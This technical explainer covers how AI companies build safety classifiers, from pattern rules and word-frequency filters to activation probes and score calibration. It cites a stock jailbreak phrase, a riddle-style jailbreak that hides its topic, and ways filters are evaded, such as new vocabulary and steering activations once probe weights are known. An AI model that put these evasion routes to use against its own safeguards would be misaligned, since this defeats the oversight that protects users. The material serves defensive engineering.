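OpenAI used the same taxonomy to train the deployed model, to sort its replies and to identify accounts for human review. This keeps the layers consistent, but if the taxonomy leaves something out, every layer is likely to miss it. OpenAI lists incomplete policy coverage among the weaknesses an attacker might exploit. The card describes the categories and the tests of the monitor, but not how OpenAI trained the monitor.

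### Labels, disagreements and past misses

Labels for a topic filter are easy to produce, and OpenAI used synthetic ones to separate biology from everything else. For the monitor's test set, however, biology experts labelled every example by hand and *cross-calibrated* their labels, which presumably means they compared judgements and agreed on a common standard.

Experts can disagree even when the policy looks clear. Suppose a reader asks about this week's clue and the reply is "think of something you'd find in a kitchen". One labeller may see this as a permitted explanation, while another thinks it gives the answer away. Often the best remedy is to state in the policy whether hints are allowed.

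If the policy can't settle a case, engineers can discard it. For *SafePyramid*, a benchmark of policy judgements, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) removed a case whenever a human reviewer disputed its label or found it ambiguous. This keeps the labels clean, but it probably makes the test easier than real traffic, where disputed cases still need a decision. Engineers can also add a label between safe and unsafe, as in the open classifier Qwen3Guard, which sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe (*AdaGuard*, 2026).

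Engineers can also train the classifier on the experts' disagreement. If three of four experts call a reply harmful, the engineers can set $y = 0.75$ in the cross-entropy formula, and a score of 0.75 then gives the lowest loss. Fractional targets like this are called *soft labels*, and they can also come from a model. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on soft labels from a large classifier, but found that ordinary labels worked about as well.

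Disagreement between experts also limits what a test can measure. If two experts agree on only 90% of borderline cases, a classifier that matches one of them on 92% is not clearly better than one that matches on 90%.

Wrong labels are a particular danger among hard negatives, which lie closest to the boundary between harmless and forbidden content. Sharma and colleagues improved the classifiers in their first system by adding jailbreak attempts and harmless prompts generated by a language model to the training data. They left this data out for the next system because preliminary experiments showed that the supposedly harmless examples were too similar to the forbidden categories and made the training data noisier. A model trying to write a harmless example close to the boundary will sometimes write a forbidden one, so hard negatives need more checking than other synthetic data, ideally by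 someone who knows the subject.

Hard negatives also have limited use if the classifier isn't capable enough to distinguish them from harmful text. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26% of those in GPQA, which are much more advanced. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so limited capability explains at least part of the problem.

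Mistakes by earlier versions are a good source of new examples. When a classifier refused too many harmless requests of a certain type, Sharma and colleagues added that type to the permitted list and retrained, which reduced false positives in preliminary experiments. OpenAI has a remediation team for attacks that get through. The team may check that the attack is reproducible and that the system missed it, patch the automated systems, update the policy and the tests, and determine whether a model needs retraining.

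Past misses should be used for testing as well as training, but the same example shouldn't be used for both. A classifier will probably catch an attack it was trained on, which is weak evidence about how it will handle a new one. When Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with larger classifiers, they used only attacks from red-teamers whose work had never been used in training. It makes sense to hold out all of a person's attacks rather than single prompts, because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other.

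### Supplying the policy at run time

Retraining takes time, and a company may want to change a policy clause immediately. In early 2024, Willner and Chakrabarti judged general language models too slow and too expensive to apply a written policy in live moderation, and looked forward to models that would specialise in this task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025 and fine-tuned from its open gpt-oss models, are an example. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI added ready-made policies, written as prompts, for products that teenagers use.

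OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the models' *F1* scores on two public moderation datasets. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, and is high only when both are high. OpenAI also ran an internal test in which a model classified each text under several policies at once, and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right.

| Model | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) | Several policies at once (accuracy) |
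|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 82.9% | 79.3% | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 82.9% | 79.9% | 43.6% |
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal classifier | 82.8% | 81.3% | 52.2% |
| gpt-5-thinking, a general model from 2025 | 79.8% | 81.0% | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before fine-tuning | 80.4% | 76.7% | 32.5% |

Fine-tuning raised the larger model's F1 by two or three points on the two public test sets, but it added nearly 14 points on the test with several policies. The model still got at least one label wrong more than half the time on that test. The smaller model did almost as well and costs less to run. The scores are not strong evidence of how well either model classifies weapons content, because the public sets cover ordinary moderation and OpenAI trained the models without any additional biological or cybersecurity data.

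OpenAI states two limits of these models. A dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still perform better, so training one may be worthwhile for complex risks. The models can also be too slow and expensive to run on all of a platform's content. OpenAI has the same problem with Safety Reasoner and handles it partly by running smaller classifiers first.

A developer can read the model's written reasoning to check why it flagged something, but the reasoning isn't fully dependable. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the developer's policy.

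*SafePyramid* is a harder test. Zhang and colleagues used language models to write 1,000 long conversations, with three policies for each. At the easiest level, a policy is a list of about 16 independent rules. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions, much as the crossword policy might add "unless the closing date has passed". At the hardest level, the policy uses invented vocabulary that the model must learn from the text. The model must name exactly the rules the conversation breaks, about six on average.

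At these three levels, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b was exactly right in 38.6%, 2.0% and 0.2% of cases. GPT-5.5, the best general model overall, was exactly right in 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9%, but it declined to judge 7.9% of cases, against 0.5% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, which is a drawback in a classifier. When Zhang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard-120b one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already picked out, its scores rose to 46.5%, 42.3% and 8.0%. So it could apply many of the rules individually but could not work through a whole policy. Judging rules one by one takes a lot of compute, since a policy at the middle level has about 29 of them.

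Naming every broken rule is much harder than deciding whether to block, so these figures understate how well the models would do as plain filters. The ten subject areas also don't include biological or chemical weapons. But dual-use policies rely heavily on exceptions, and exceptions were the main source of error for most models at the middle level. A common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase seemed to match its condition, even though the rest of the conversation ruled the exception out.

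### Open models that reason less

Several newer open models accept a policy at run time but are designed to reason less. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B on explanations that a larger model wrote for labeled examples. It cut each explanation to one sentence so that the small model would learn to be brief. Developers can switch the reasoning off for standard categories. NVIDIA recommends leaving it on for complex or novel policies, and warns that performance may still drop on very specific ones.

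*SingGuard* (2026) trains its model on the same content labelled differently under different rules. "Teapot" would be a violation under the newspaper's policy and acceptable under one that allows spoilers. A model can't get both right by memorising what is harmful, so it has to use the policy text. *SingGuard* also has a mode that stops after a quick verdict if the model is confident, and a slow mode that works through the rules one at a time. *AdaGuard* decides separately for each policy whether to reason, so a single response can include reasoning about a difficult policy and none about an easy one.

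*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) compresses the classifier's reasoning into ten internal steps that never appear as text. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 84.5% accuracy on tests of policy judgement and ran about 11 times as fast as a model of the same size that writes its reasoning out. A developer can't read the ten steps, but the verdict still identifies the policy clause that the content broke.

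### Fixed training compared with run-time policies

| | Policy learned in training | Policy supplied at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Better where there are many good labels | Reasonable on simple rules, weak on exceptions and unfamiliar terms |
| Changing a clause | New examples, retraining, testing | Editing the text, testing |
| Cost | High before launch, low per exchange | Low before launch, higher per exchange |

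OpenAI doesn't say how much better a dedicated classifier can be, but Sharma and colleagues compared fine-tuned and prompted classifiers on chemical weapons. Their fine-tuned classifiers, built on the small Claude 3.5 Haiku, stopped more jailbreaks than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when prompted to do the same task, even with 32 worked examples in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wasn't specially trained to apply policies, so a current model that was, like gpt-oss-safeguard, might narrow the gap.

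The difference in speed between retraining a classifier and editing a prompt is smaller than it looks. Synthetic data makes retraining faster because nobody has to collect examples by hand. Editing a prompt takes a minute, but the new prompt still needs testing. If the newspaper adds "unless the closing date has passed", the classifier may start applying the exception to puzzles that are still open, the kind of mistake Zhang and colleagues found.

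Reasoning before a verdict raises the cost of classification by a larger percentage for a short exchange than it does for a long one. In a sample of Claude.ai traffic, Sharma and colleagues found that exchanges averaged about 19,300 input tokens and 600 reply tokens. Prompted classifiers that reasoned before their verdicts wrote about 480 extra tokens per exchange. If a token that a model writes costs five times as much as one it only processes, this reasoning adds about 12% to the cost of classifying an average exchange. It would make classifying a 500-token exchange nearly six times as expensive.

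If a cheap filter escalates 5% of traffic, running a classifier that reasons on that traffic would cost only about 30% as much as running the plain classifier on everything. Delay is harder to avoid, because users may have to wait while the classifier reasons about an escalated exchange.

For biological and chemical weapons, fixed training is probably the better default because the policy changes slowly, the company has the resources to generate the data, and it can train on every new attack it finds. Run-time policies are more useful for a new kind of misuse that has no examples yet. A company can also combine the two by writing a run-time clause on the day it discovers a gap and using it until the retrained classifier is ready.

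## How the cheap first stage works

The large classifier judges only the exchanges that the first-stage filter passes on, however well it is trained. Engineers have built these filters from fixed rules, word counts, small language models and the deployed model's own activations. Each kind of filter uses different information, which largely determines what it misses.

### Pattern rules

A pattern rule checks the raw characters of a text against a fixed description, usually written as a *regular expression*, a compact notation for describing strings. For example, "four groups of four digits" matches most payment card numbers. The check takes less than a millisecond and needs no training.

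Rules work well when the target has a fixed form. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a moderation system that uses rules to find phone numbers, card numbers and tax identifiers, and a small model to find names and street addresses, which have no fixed form. Harmful requests also have no fixed form. A rule that looks for "ignore previous instructions", a common jailbreak phrase, misses paraphrases and flags a teacher who quotes the phrase in a lesson.

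Rules do more damage when they return final verdicts than when they escalate prompts to another classifier. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a pipeline that put a set of rules in front of a better classifier and let the rules return final verdicts. The rules settled 18% of the prompts in the main test, and the pipeline's F1 score fell from 0.968 to 0.909. Those prompts never reached the better classifier, so it couldn't correct the rules' mistakes.

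### Word frequencies

A word-frequency filter turns a text into a long list of numbers, one for each word or fragment it knows. The usual measure is TF-IDF, which multiplies how often a word occurs in the text by a factor that grows as the word gets rarer elsewhere:

$$\text{tf-idf} = (\text{count in this text}) \times \log\frac{\text{number of texts}}{\text{number of texts with the word}}$$

The word "the" scores close to zero in every text, while "pathogen" scores highly in the few texts that contain it. Majhi and colleagues used single words, pairs of words and runs of three to five characters as features, up to about 20,000 in total. They added eight simple measures, such as prompt length and share of punctuation.

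A second step turns these numbers into a score. A linear *support vector machine* computes a weighted sum, using weights that separate the harmful training examples from the harmless ones by the widest possible margin. *Boosted trees* are a long series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Both run on ordinary processors. In the same study, a support vector machine took 3.4 milliseconds per prompt and cost \$0.17 per million prompts, while boosted trees took 49 milliseconds and cost \$2.77. A fine-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters cost \$13.54 per million.

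These filters are weak against unfamiliar vocabulary. A word that never occurred in training adds nothing to the sum, so an attack written in new words scores much like bland text. Majhi and colleagues trained their classifiers on four collections of jailbreak data and tested them on five others. The boosted trees gave 72% of the new attacks a confident "harmless" score. The pipeline escalated a prompt only when its score was within 0.15 of the midpoint, so these attacks never reached the next stage. A narrower band of 0.05 did even worse.

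When Majhi and colleagues garbled text by replacing letters with digits, dropping characters and inserting invisible ones, the boosted trees held up much better than the fine-tuned language model. Parts of a garbled word often stay intact, which probably helps a filter that counts fragments.

### Small encoder models

Word counts mostly ignore word order, so "the virus kills the cell" and "the cell kills the virus" produce nearly the same features. An *encoder*, a small language model that returns scores instead of writing an answer, processes a whole text at once, so it can take order and context into account.

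The models in *GLiNER Guard* have 145 to 209 million parameters. In one pass, they estimate whether a text is safe, which category of harm it belongs to and whether it looks like an attack, and they mark any personal data. The smallest model took about 0.02 seconds per text, compared with 0.74 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter moderation model. It encodes the category names separately from the text and stores the result, so it needs little computation even with a long list of categories.

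Minko and colleagues report that their encoders, which they trained on at most 384 tokens at a time, do worse than large models on replies, non-English text and long texts. The average Claude.ai exchange in Sharma and colleagues' sample was about fifty times that length.

Small encoders also tend to be good at one narrow task. Majhi and colleagues tried several ready-made ones. A model trained to detect *prompt injection*, meaning instructions hidden in material that the deployed model processes, scored an F1 of 0.72 on the main test and 0.004 on the unfamiliar collections. Another flagged 95% of the harmless prompts in the main test. Llama Guard 3, a larger moderation model from Meta, scored zero on all the jailbreak tests because its 14 categories describe harmful content, and most of the test prompts contained only attempts to get around a safeguard.

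### Topic classifiers

A topic classifier estimates the probability that a text concerns a given subject, such as biology. Any classifier that does this narrow task counts as one, whether it uses word frequencies, an encoder or a probe.

Recognizing a text's subject is fairly easy because related words appear throughout the text. A dangerous question about viruses shares most of its vocabulary with a textbook, so textbooks provide plenty of training material and the filter doesn't need examples of attacks. A new style of jailbreak should have little effect on the filter as long as the text still mentions viruses.

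The first stage fails when an attacker disguises the subject of the text. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a user asks for the solution to a riddle about capturing "winter's breath", which is born from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". The reply explains, in the language of a fairy tale, how to make hydrochloric acid. The prompt contains a few clues, including a mention of litmus, but a topic classifier that read only the reply would probably pass it.

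### Activation probes

Unlike these filters, which start from the text, an activation probe uses computation that the deployed model has already done. As the model processes a token, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called *activations*, which the next layer builds on. To answer a request, the model must represent its meaning in some form, so the activations probably also contain information about harm.

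A *linear probe* turns the activations at one token into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of learned weights of the same length, and $b$ is a learned constant. The raw score, or *logit*, is $z = w \cdot a + b$. It can be any number, and $\sigma$ converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. For example, if the activations are 2 and −1, the weights are 1.5 and 1, and $b = -1$, the logit is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and the probability is 0.73. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$ and leaves the deployed model unchanged. Anthropic's probe takes the activations of all layers together, and it did worse when Cunningham and colleagues used only every second or every fourth layer.

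To show how cheap this is, they use Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters, which they take to have 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. The probe needs one multiplication and one addition for every activation, which comes to

$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000$$

operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. By the same rule, Gemma 3 27B itself needs about 54 billion operations per token, so the probe adds less than a thousandth of a percent to the cost of running it.

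A probe also adds almost no delay because it can run while the deployed model is writing, whereas a separate guard model adds its full running time. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) therefore gives the total delay with a probe as the longer of the probe's and the deployed model's running times, rather than their sum. Its 12.6-million-parameter probe is far larger than a linear one, but it still ran in under a millisecond alongside an 8-billion-parameter model that typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds to generate its output.

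A probe's weights work only on the activations of the model it was trained on, so a company has to train a new probe for every model it deploys. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), which proposes a standalone filter, raises two further objections. A probe can't screen a prompt before the deployed model has processed it, and a business that builds its product on another company's closed model can't read that model's activations. These limits are less of a problem for a developer such as Anthropic or Google than for its customers.

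*Safety Beyond the Interface* also argues that probes are harder to attack because outsiders have no access to the activations. This is true, and a cascade can escalate without leaving any trace an attacker could learn from. But an attacker can still try many wordings and keep those that work, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment showed that a probe can fail badly once somebody knows its weights.

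### How Anthropic trains its probe

A probe that runs during a reply produces a score at every token, and a single high score can interrupt the reply. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways to suit this use.

The first is to average the logits over the last 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\left(w \cdot a_{t-k} + b\right)$$

Suppose the probe's logit for a harmless reply is −2 at almost every token but jumps to 12 at one odd word. Without averaging, the probe would be almost certain of harm at that word. The average over the 16-token window is (12 − 30)/16, or about −1.1, which is still on the harmless side. A harmful passage usually lasts longer than one word, so its average stays high. Once the probe is in use, the system replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so it has to store only one number per conversation.

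The second change addresses the problem that labelling whole replies teaches a classifier to score even a harmless opening as partly harmful. For example, replies A and B may begin with the same harmless opening, but A then gives forbidden instructions and is labelled 1, while B stays harmless and is labelled 0.

Cunningham and colleagues weight the loss at each token by how harmful the probe currently thinks the text is:

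$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t g_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad g_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the highest scores, and is set to 1. In a simplified example, the opening and the rest of each reply count as one position each. The probe gives the opening a logit of −4 in both replies, and gives the rest +4 in A and −4 in B. The opening's score in A does not match the label, so its loss is about 4. But its weight is only $e^{-4}/(e^{-4}+e^{4})$, or 0.03%, so the total loss for A is about 0.02, the same as for B. If both positions in A had equal weight, the loss would be about 2. The softmax weighting therefore lets the probe correctly score the opening as harmless in both replies while adding almost nothing to the loss.

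The probe can't get a low loss by scoring everything as harmless, because the weights always add up to 1. If it gave both parts of A a logit of −4, the loss would be about 4. False alarms also raise the loss. If the probe gave the second half of B a logit of +4, nearly all of the weight would fall on that mistake.

On stored attacks from red-teamers, the probe trained with both changes missed the fewest, and the one trained with neither missed the most. But the probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) calls probes "Risk Detectors, Not Context Adjudicators" in its full title, and the extra flags on science fit that description. In a cascade, the large classifier can clear those requests.

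### Short harmful passages in long prompts

Some models accept a million tokens at once, such as a whole codebase. Google DeepMind researchers found that the simplest probes fail on inputs this long. Their work on Gemini covers only prompts, and only for cyber attacks, using activations from a single layer in the middle of the model.

The simplest way to score a whole prompt is to average the logits of all its tokens. Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens with a logit of 5 each, and every other token has a logit of −1. In a 200-token prompt, the average is 2, and the probe flags it. In a million-token prompt, the average is −0.9994, which is almost the same as the score of harmless code.

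An *attention probe* replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but a long prompt can still dilute a harmful request. If each harmful token gets 400 times the weight of an ordinary one, the harmful request has 99.8% of the total weight in the short prompt but only about 4% in the long one, because the long prompt has so many more ordinary tokens.

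*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* proposes a design called MultiMax, which keeps only the highest score:

$$f = \sum_{h} \max_j \,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

Here $y_j$ is the activation at token $j$ after a small neural network transforms it. Each $v_h$ is a separate list of learned weights that can respond to a different sign of an attack. Adding harmless text can't lower the maximum, so the harmful request in the example scores 5 however long the prompt is.

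However, a longer prompt also has more chances to produce a freak score. If one harmless token in 10 million scores high by accident, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, and a million-token prompt has a chance of almost 10%. The researchers' *rolling-window* probe reduces this risk by averaging first and taking the maximum afterwards. It computes an attention-weighted average over each run of 10 tokens and keeps the highest:

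$$f = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its weight. A single odd token now counts for less (unless it happens to have most of the weight in its window), and distant text has no effect on the window with the attack in it.

The researchers tested these designs on prompts, most of which were longer than 900,000 tokens. They filled the prompts with code and placed the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code.

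| How the probe combines its scores | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Maximum of single tokens (MultiMax) | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum of 10-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

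As the last row shows, an ordinary attention probe can handle long prompts if engineers train it on them. But the activations for a million tokens take up so much memory that training on long prompts required 22 times the resources. The window design does nearly as well after training on short prompts alone. An automated search, in which a language model wrote and tested about 2,500 probe designs, also produced designs based on a maximum.

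The window probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks that built up over several conversation turns. Every passage in such an attack can look harmless on its own, so a 10-token window may contain little evidence of the attack.

Anthropic and Google use similar designs, in which the probe reacts only to high scores over a short run of tokens. The maximum of a running average in the table is close to what Anthropic's probe computes in use, but the 13.6% false alarm rate listed for it doesn't apply to that probe. Google's version used one layer and was trained without the changes to the loss. Cunningham and colleagues cut their test exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so their good results provide little evidence about prompts fifty times as long.

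### Screening for a topic or for suspicion

A company also has to choose whether the filter detects sensitive topics, as OpenAI's does, or suspected attacks, as Anthropic's does. Anthropic trains its probe on the same kind of examples as its large classifier, so the probe approximates the classifier's output.

How much harmless traffic a topic filter escalates depends on the product. A biology filter escalates little of a general chatbot's traffic because few requests involve biology. In a service for biology laboratories, the same filter would escalate nearly everything and save almost no computation. A filter for cyber attacks has the same problem in a coding assistant, where harmful requests closely resemble everyday programming.

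Topic filters also do little to reduce false refusals. When the large classifier would wrongly block a virologist's question, that question is almost always about biology, so the topic filter escalates it.

A filter that flags suspicious text needlessly escalates harmless text that resembles an attack. This includes the scientific requests mentioned above, and probably also puzzles, ciphers and role-play, because many jailbreaks use those forms.

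The two kinds of filter also miss different things. A topic filter misses dangerous requests when the attacker disguises the topic or the company has defined it too narrowly. For example, someone who asks how to get around a supplier's identity checks may never use a biological term. A filter for suspicion can miss an attack unlike those in its training data, even if the attack names the virus. Cunningham and colleagues set the first-stage threshold of their earlier two-stage system to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming, which gives good protection against known methods but can't guarantee much against new ones.

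For biological weapons in a general chatbot, a topic filter is probably the safer choice, because new jailbreaks appear much more often than new ways of discussing viruses without mentioning biology. For cyber attacks, a filter for suspicion makes more sense. A company could also run both and escalate whatever either one flags. An attacker would then have to hide both the subject and the attempt, and the escalation rate would be at most the sum of the two filters' rates.

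### Letting the probe decide alone

If a probe takes this little compute and is reasonably accurate, a company might not need the large classifier at all. In *Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs*, Li and Xue (2026) propose moderating with a probe alone. They argue that a second model can double the cost of serving a reply, and that one which waits for the complete reply flags harmful text only after the user has read it. In their measurements, such a model added about half a second per reply.

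The probe is a small neural network with 1,024 hidden units, trained on activations from layer 21 of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. It did better than a linear probe. Its training labels came from Qwen3Guard, the large open classifier mentioned earlier, so it learned to imitate that classifier. It scores each reply as the model writes it and stops the model when the scores pass a threshold. Scoring every second token worked about as well as scoring every token. On the paper's own Chinese test set, the probe stopped about 92% of unsafe replies within the first fifth of their length.

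Its verdicts matched Qwen3Guard's closely, with an F1 of 0.94 on complete replies. This measures agreement with the classifier that supplied the labels, so the probe also gets credit for copying its mistakes. Li and Xue therefore ran a second test on 1,000 English replies that people had labelled, half of them unsafe:

| | Probe | Separate guard models |
|---|---|---|
| F1 at the default threshold | 0.50 | about 0.85 |
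| F1 at a threshold tuned for the task | 0.795 | not applicable |
| Extra memory | 8 MB | 14–16 GB |
| Extra operations per request | 0.6 billion | 1,300–8,000 billion |
| Extra delay | about 0.1 ms | 40–600 ms |

Several other projects let a probe intervene by itself. Xuan and colleagues trained their moderation head on labels for individual tokens as well as whole sentences, so that it could classify a reply partway through. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) uses the activations at the first few tokens of a reply to stop attacks in which the user writes the opening of the model's answer. *AERIC* (2026) adds a second head that detects signs that a conversation is moving in a safe or supportive direction, which should help with grim but harmless conversations.

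Anthropic's probe and Li and Xue's both score the reply while the model writes it, although Li and Xue present this as an advance on Anthropic's design. Their system differs in that it has no second model, and their results show why that is risky in a high-sensitivity context. At the tuned threshold, the probe had a recall of 79% and a precision of 80%. Half of the test replies were safe, so it must have flagged about 99 of the 500 safe ones, a false positive rate of 20%. Ordinary traffic would be easier than this test set, but a public product would need a far lower rate. At the default threshold, the false positive rate was under 3%, but the probe missed 65% of the unsafe replies.

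The probe was also weakest on disguised text, such as words spelt with lookalike characters. Li and Xue did not test it against people trying to evade it, but they note that someone who knew the probe's weights could steer the activations away from what it detects.

Better probes would make the proposal more attractive, and Google's best ones came close to a prompted language model in overall error. But removing the second model from a working cascade saves little money, because that model runs on only a few percent of traffic. A probe alone seems reasonable for ordinary moderation, where a missed insult does limited harm and speed matters a lot. For weapons and cyber attacks, Li and Xue's own discussion of costs supports a cascade in which the probe screens all traffic and a full guard model checks the small share it flags.

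## Setting thresholds and calibrating scores

Li and Xue's probe missed 65% of unsafe replies at its default threshold and 21% at a tuned one. Engineers often call choosing a threshold *calibration*, but they also use the word for adjusting scores to match real frequencies, so that about 70% of the exchanges with a score of 0.7 are harmful. The two jobs are mostly separate. If an engineer halves the threshold and every score, the classifier flags the same exchanges as before, but the scores no longer match real frequencies.

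### Scores as probabilities

To check whether scores match frequencies, engineers sort test examples into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with the share of its examples that are harmful. A plot of these pairs is a *reliability curve*, and for a perfectly calibrated classifier it is a straight diagonal line. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the curve to a single number:

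$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ of the $N$ examples fall in bin $m$, $\text{conf}_m$ is the average confidence in that bin, and $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of its verdicts that are correct. Studies of guard models usually define confidence as the probability the model gives to the verdict it chose, so a 10% probability of harm counts as 90% confidence in "safe". Suppose a model's verdicts fall into two bins. The first has 800 verdicts, with an average confidence of 95% and 85% correct. The second has 200, with an average confidence of 60% and 60% correct. The model's ECE is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0%, or 8%.

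*Temperature scaling* corrects scores by dividing every logit by a constant $T$ before converting it to a probability, so that $p = \sigma(z/T)$. A logit of 4 gives 98% without scaling, but 88% with $T = 2$. Engineers choose the $T$ that best fits the labels in a held-out set. The order of the scores stays the same, so temperature scaling can't improve the trade-off between recall and false positives.

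*Isotonic regression* is more flexible. It maps scores to probabilities using a step function that never decreases, fitted to the observed frequencies. If the shares of harmful examples in four equally large bins, ordered by score, are 2%, 10%, 8% and 40%, the middle two are out of order, so the method merges them at 9%. It can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but needs plenty of examples at every score level, including the high scores that are rare in real traffic.

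### The threshold that minimises cost

With true probabilities, a company could calculate its threshold from two costs. Let $p$ be the probability that an exchange is harmful, $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. Blocking the exchange has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and allowing it has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Blocking is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

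If a wrongful refusal costs \$50 and a miss costs \$5,000, as in some of the earlier examples, the threshold is 50/5,050, or about 1%, so the company should block even exchanges that are almost 99% likely to be harmless. For the cheap filter, a false alarm may cost little more than the \$0.001 call to the large classifier, so the formula gives a threshold of about one in five million.

The formula is hard to use when harm is rare, because a classifier's scores reflect the mix of examples in its training data. Let $s$ be the score, $\pi_0$ the harmful share of the training data and $\pi$ the base rate in real traffic. Bayes' rule gives the corrected odds:

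$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

Suppose half the training examples were harmful, but only one real exchange in 100,000 is. A score of 0.99 means odds of harm of 99 to 1 in the training data. For real exchanges, the corrected odds are 99 × 1/99,999, so the probability of harm is about 0.1%. An exchange that scores 0.5 is only as likely to be harmful as the average real exchange, but applying the 1% threshold to uncorrected scores would block it.

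After the correction, the 1% threshold corresponds to a score of about 0.999, or 0.9999 if the base rate were one in a million. A company doesn't know its base rate well enough to choose between the two, and small errors in the scores matter a great deal in that range. The correction also assumes that the harmless training examples resemble harmless traffic, which is untrue if engineers have added many hard negatives.

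The guard model in *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption about the base rate explicit. The model estimates how likely a text would be among unsafe texts and among safe texts, and its score $s$ is the logarithm of the first estimate divided by the second. The probability that the text is unsafe is $\sigma(s)$ only if safe and unsafe texts are equally common. At a base rate of one unsafe text in 100,000, the probability is $\sigma(s - 11.5)$.

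Lek and colleagues also point out that if the two likelihoods are exact, a threshold on their ratio gives the highest possible recall for any given false positive rate. A company can choose that threshold from the false positive rate without knowing the base rate.

### How well calibrated guard models are

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad study of guard model calibration. It tested nine open guard models on 12 datasets and found most of them overconfident. Even the best had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on replies. Several models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Calibration was also poor on jailbreaks, where a model can give a wrong verdict with high confidence because the attack is unfamiliar.

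Some of the errors came from crude cues. The original Llama Guard gave "safe" a probability of 18% when the whole prompt was the word "unsafe", compared with 76% when the prompt was blank. Llama Guard 3's score for a reply depended partly on the prompt. It rated a blank reply 63% likely to be safe after harmless prompts but only 16% after harmful ones.

Liu and colleagues then tried to correct the scores without retraining. They fitted a temperature on one small dataset and applied it to the others, which lowered the average ECE on replies for eight of the nine models. The ECE of the best-calibrated model rose from 11.4% to 14.5%, which shows that a correction fitted on one kind of text can worsen calibration on another. They also tried *contextual calibration*, which divides each verdict's probability by the probability the model gives that verdict for a blank input. This helped most models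 on prompts but raised the ECE of the best-calibrated one from 14.4% to 24.1%.

Newer guard models are somewhat better calibrated. Lek and colleagues report an ECE of 8.75% for their model and 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35–40% by training them to be robust to differences in wording, but the 8-billion-parameter version still had an ECE of about 23% on one dataset. General models prompted to act as safety classifiers can be just as overconfident. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), one model that judges images and text had an average confidence of 94% and an accuracy of 66%.

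Overconfidence is especially harmful in a cascade that escalates only uncertain cases, because a confident mistake never reaches the large classifier. *UniGuard* (2026) penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence in training, since a system can still escalate an uncertain case or pass it to a person.

A related problem may arise when a reasoning classifier has settled on a verdict by the end of its written reasoning. Its final score may then be close to 0 or 1, leaving little room for a threshold between the clear cases and the doubtful ones. Running the classifier several times and averaging its verdicts might not help much. When Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, made a guard model for text and images reason afresh, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% of those on images changed. Na's own guard model scores an exchange in a single pass,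 without reasoning, and its output layer allows intermediate scores.

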